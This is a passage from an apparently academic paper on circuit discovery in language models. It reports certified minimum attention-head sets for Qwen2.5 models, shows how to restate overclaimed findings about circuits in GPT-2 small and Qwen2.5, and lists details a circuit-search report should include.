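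All 118 universal claims tested received a certificate. In six of the 16 combinations, the certificates established the exact minimum size at the 90% threshold, because the smallest set found was just one head larger than the sets ruled out. For recalling capitals, the minimum is two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models. Each exact size depends on two or three certificates, so its chance of error can be as high as 15%.

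In the other ten combinations, a gap remained between the lower and upper limits on the size of the smallest sufficient set. For the indirect-object task in the largest model, that set has between two and seven heads. If the minimum is seven, proving it would require ruling out about 3 × 10¹⁴ sets of six. If it is lower, a better search might find a smaller set, which a few hundred or a few thousand experiments could then certify. The search procedure still affects the reported range, although the certificate protects against reporting a false upper limit.

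### Three claims rewritten

Saying that "the indirect-object circuit in the 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has seven heads" implies that the smallest set found is the smallest that exists. A defensible version describes the model first and then the search: "Some set of seven heads passes the swap test on more than 90% of prompt pairs, and no single head does. A search that combined 24 preselected heads found no smaller set that passed, but it did not rule out sets of two to six heads."

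When barred from using a core of three edges in GPT-2 small, DiscoGP found no sheaf that solved more than 80% of a mixture of two sentence templates for the indirect-object task. When it searched for each template separately, it found accurate sheaves without those edges. Reporting both results is better than claiming that GPT-2 small needs the three edges to do the task, which the failed search doesn't establish. The report should also give the number of runs and the settings, because readers can't otherwise judge how thorough the search was.

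Suppose researchers search a model's activations for a direction that encodes whether the user is an expert, and find none. Instead of claiming that the model has no mechanism for tracking this, they could write: "Twenty runs in each layer found no direction that passed the swap test. The same procedure found the information in 45 of 50 test networks that were known to store it along a direction. It cannot detect information stored in a non-linear form." This leaves open whether the model has the mechanism, but readers can judge how likely the search was to find it.

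### What to report

Some studies already report many of the necessary details. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software library for finding and testing circuits, states its default metric, sparsity and random seed, and lists the other settings in an appendix, so readers can repeat the experiments. A single seed is reasonable for checking that software works, but it doesn't show how much the circuit depends on the seed.

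A report on a circuit search should state:

- **Graph:** which components count as nodes, and whether the graph separates the inputs to each head and the token positions.
- **Prompts:** where they come from, how many the search used, and how many the researchers kept for the final test.
- **Ablation:** what replaces the signals from outside the circuit, and whether the result holds with another kind of replacement.
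- **Metric:** how the study measures faithfulness, and how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model. Geng and colleagues found that a standard metric can prefer the worse of two circuits even when the researchers made both by editing known circuits, without any search.
- **Threshold:** the tolerance, whether the researchers chose it in advance, and how far the circuit is from it.
- **Procedure:** the algorithm, its objective, its starting point, the order of its tests and any preselection of components.
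- **Budget:** the number of model runs, gradient steps and restarts, and whether the search finished or ran out of tests.
- **Seeds:** how many the researchers tried, and what each one changed.
- **Failed runs:** how many runs returned no faithful circuit, or one much larger than the best.
- **Distinct circuits:** how many the search found, how often it returned each one, how much they overlap, and what rule determines whether two circuits count as different.
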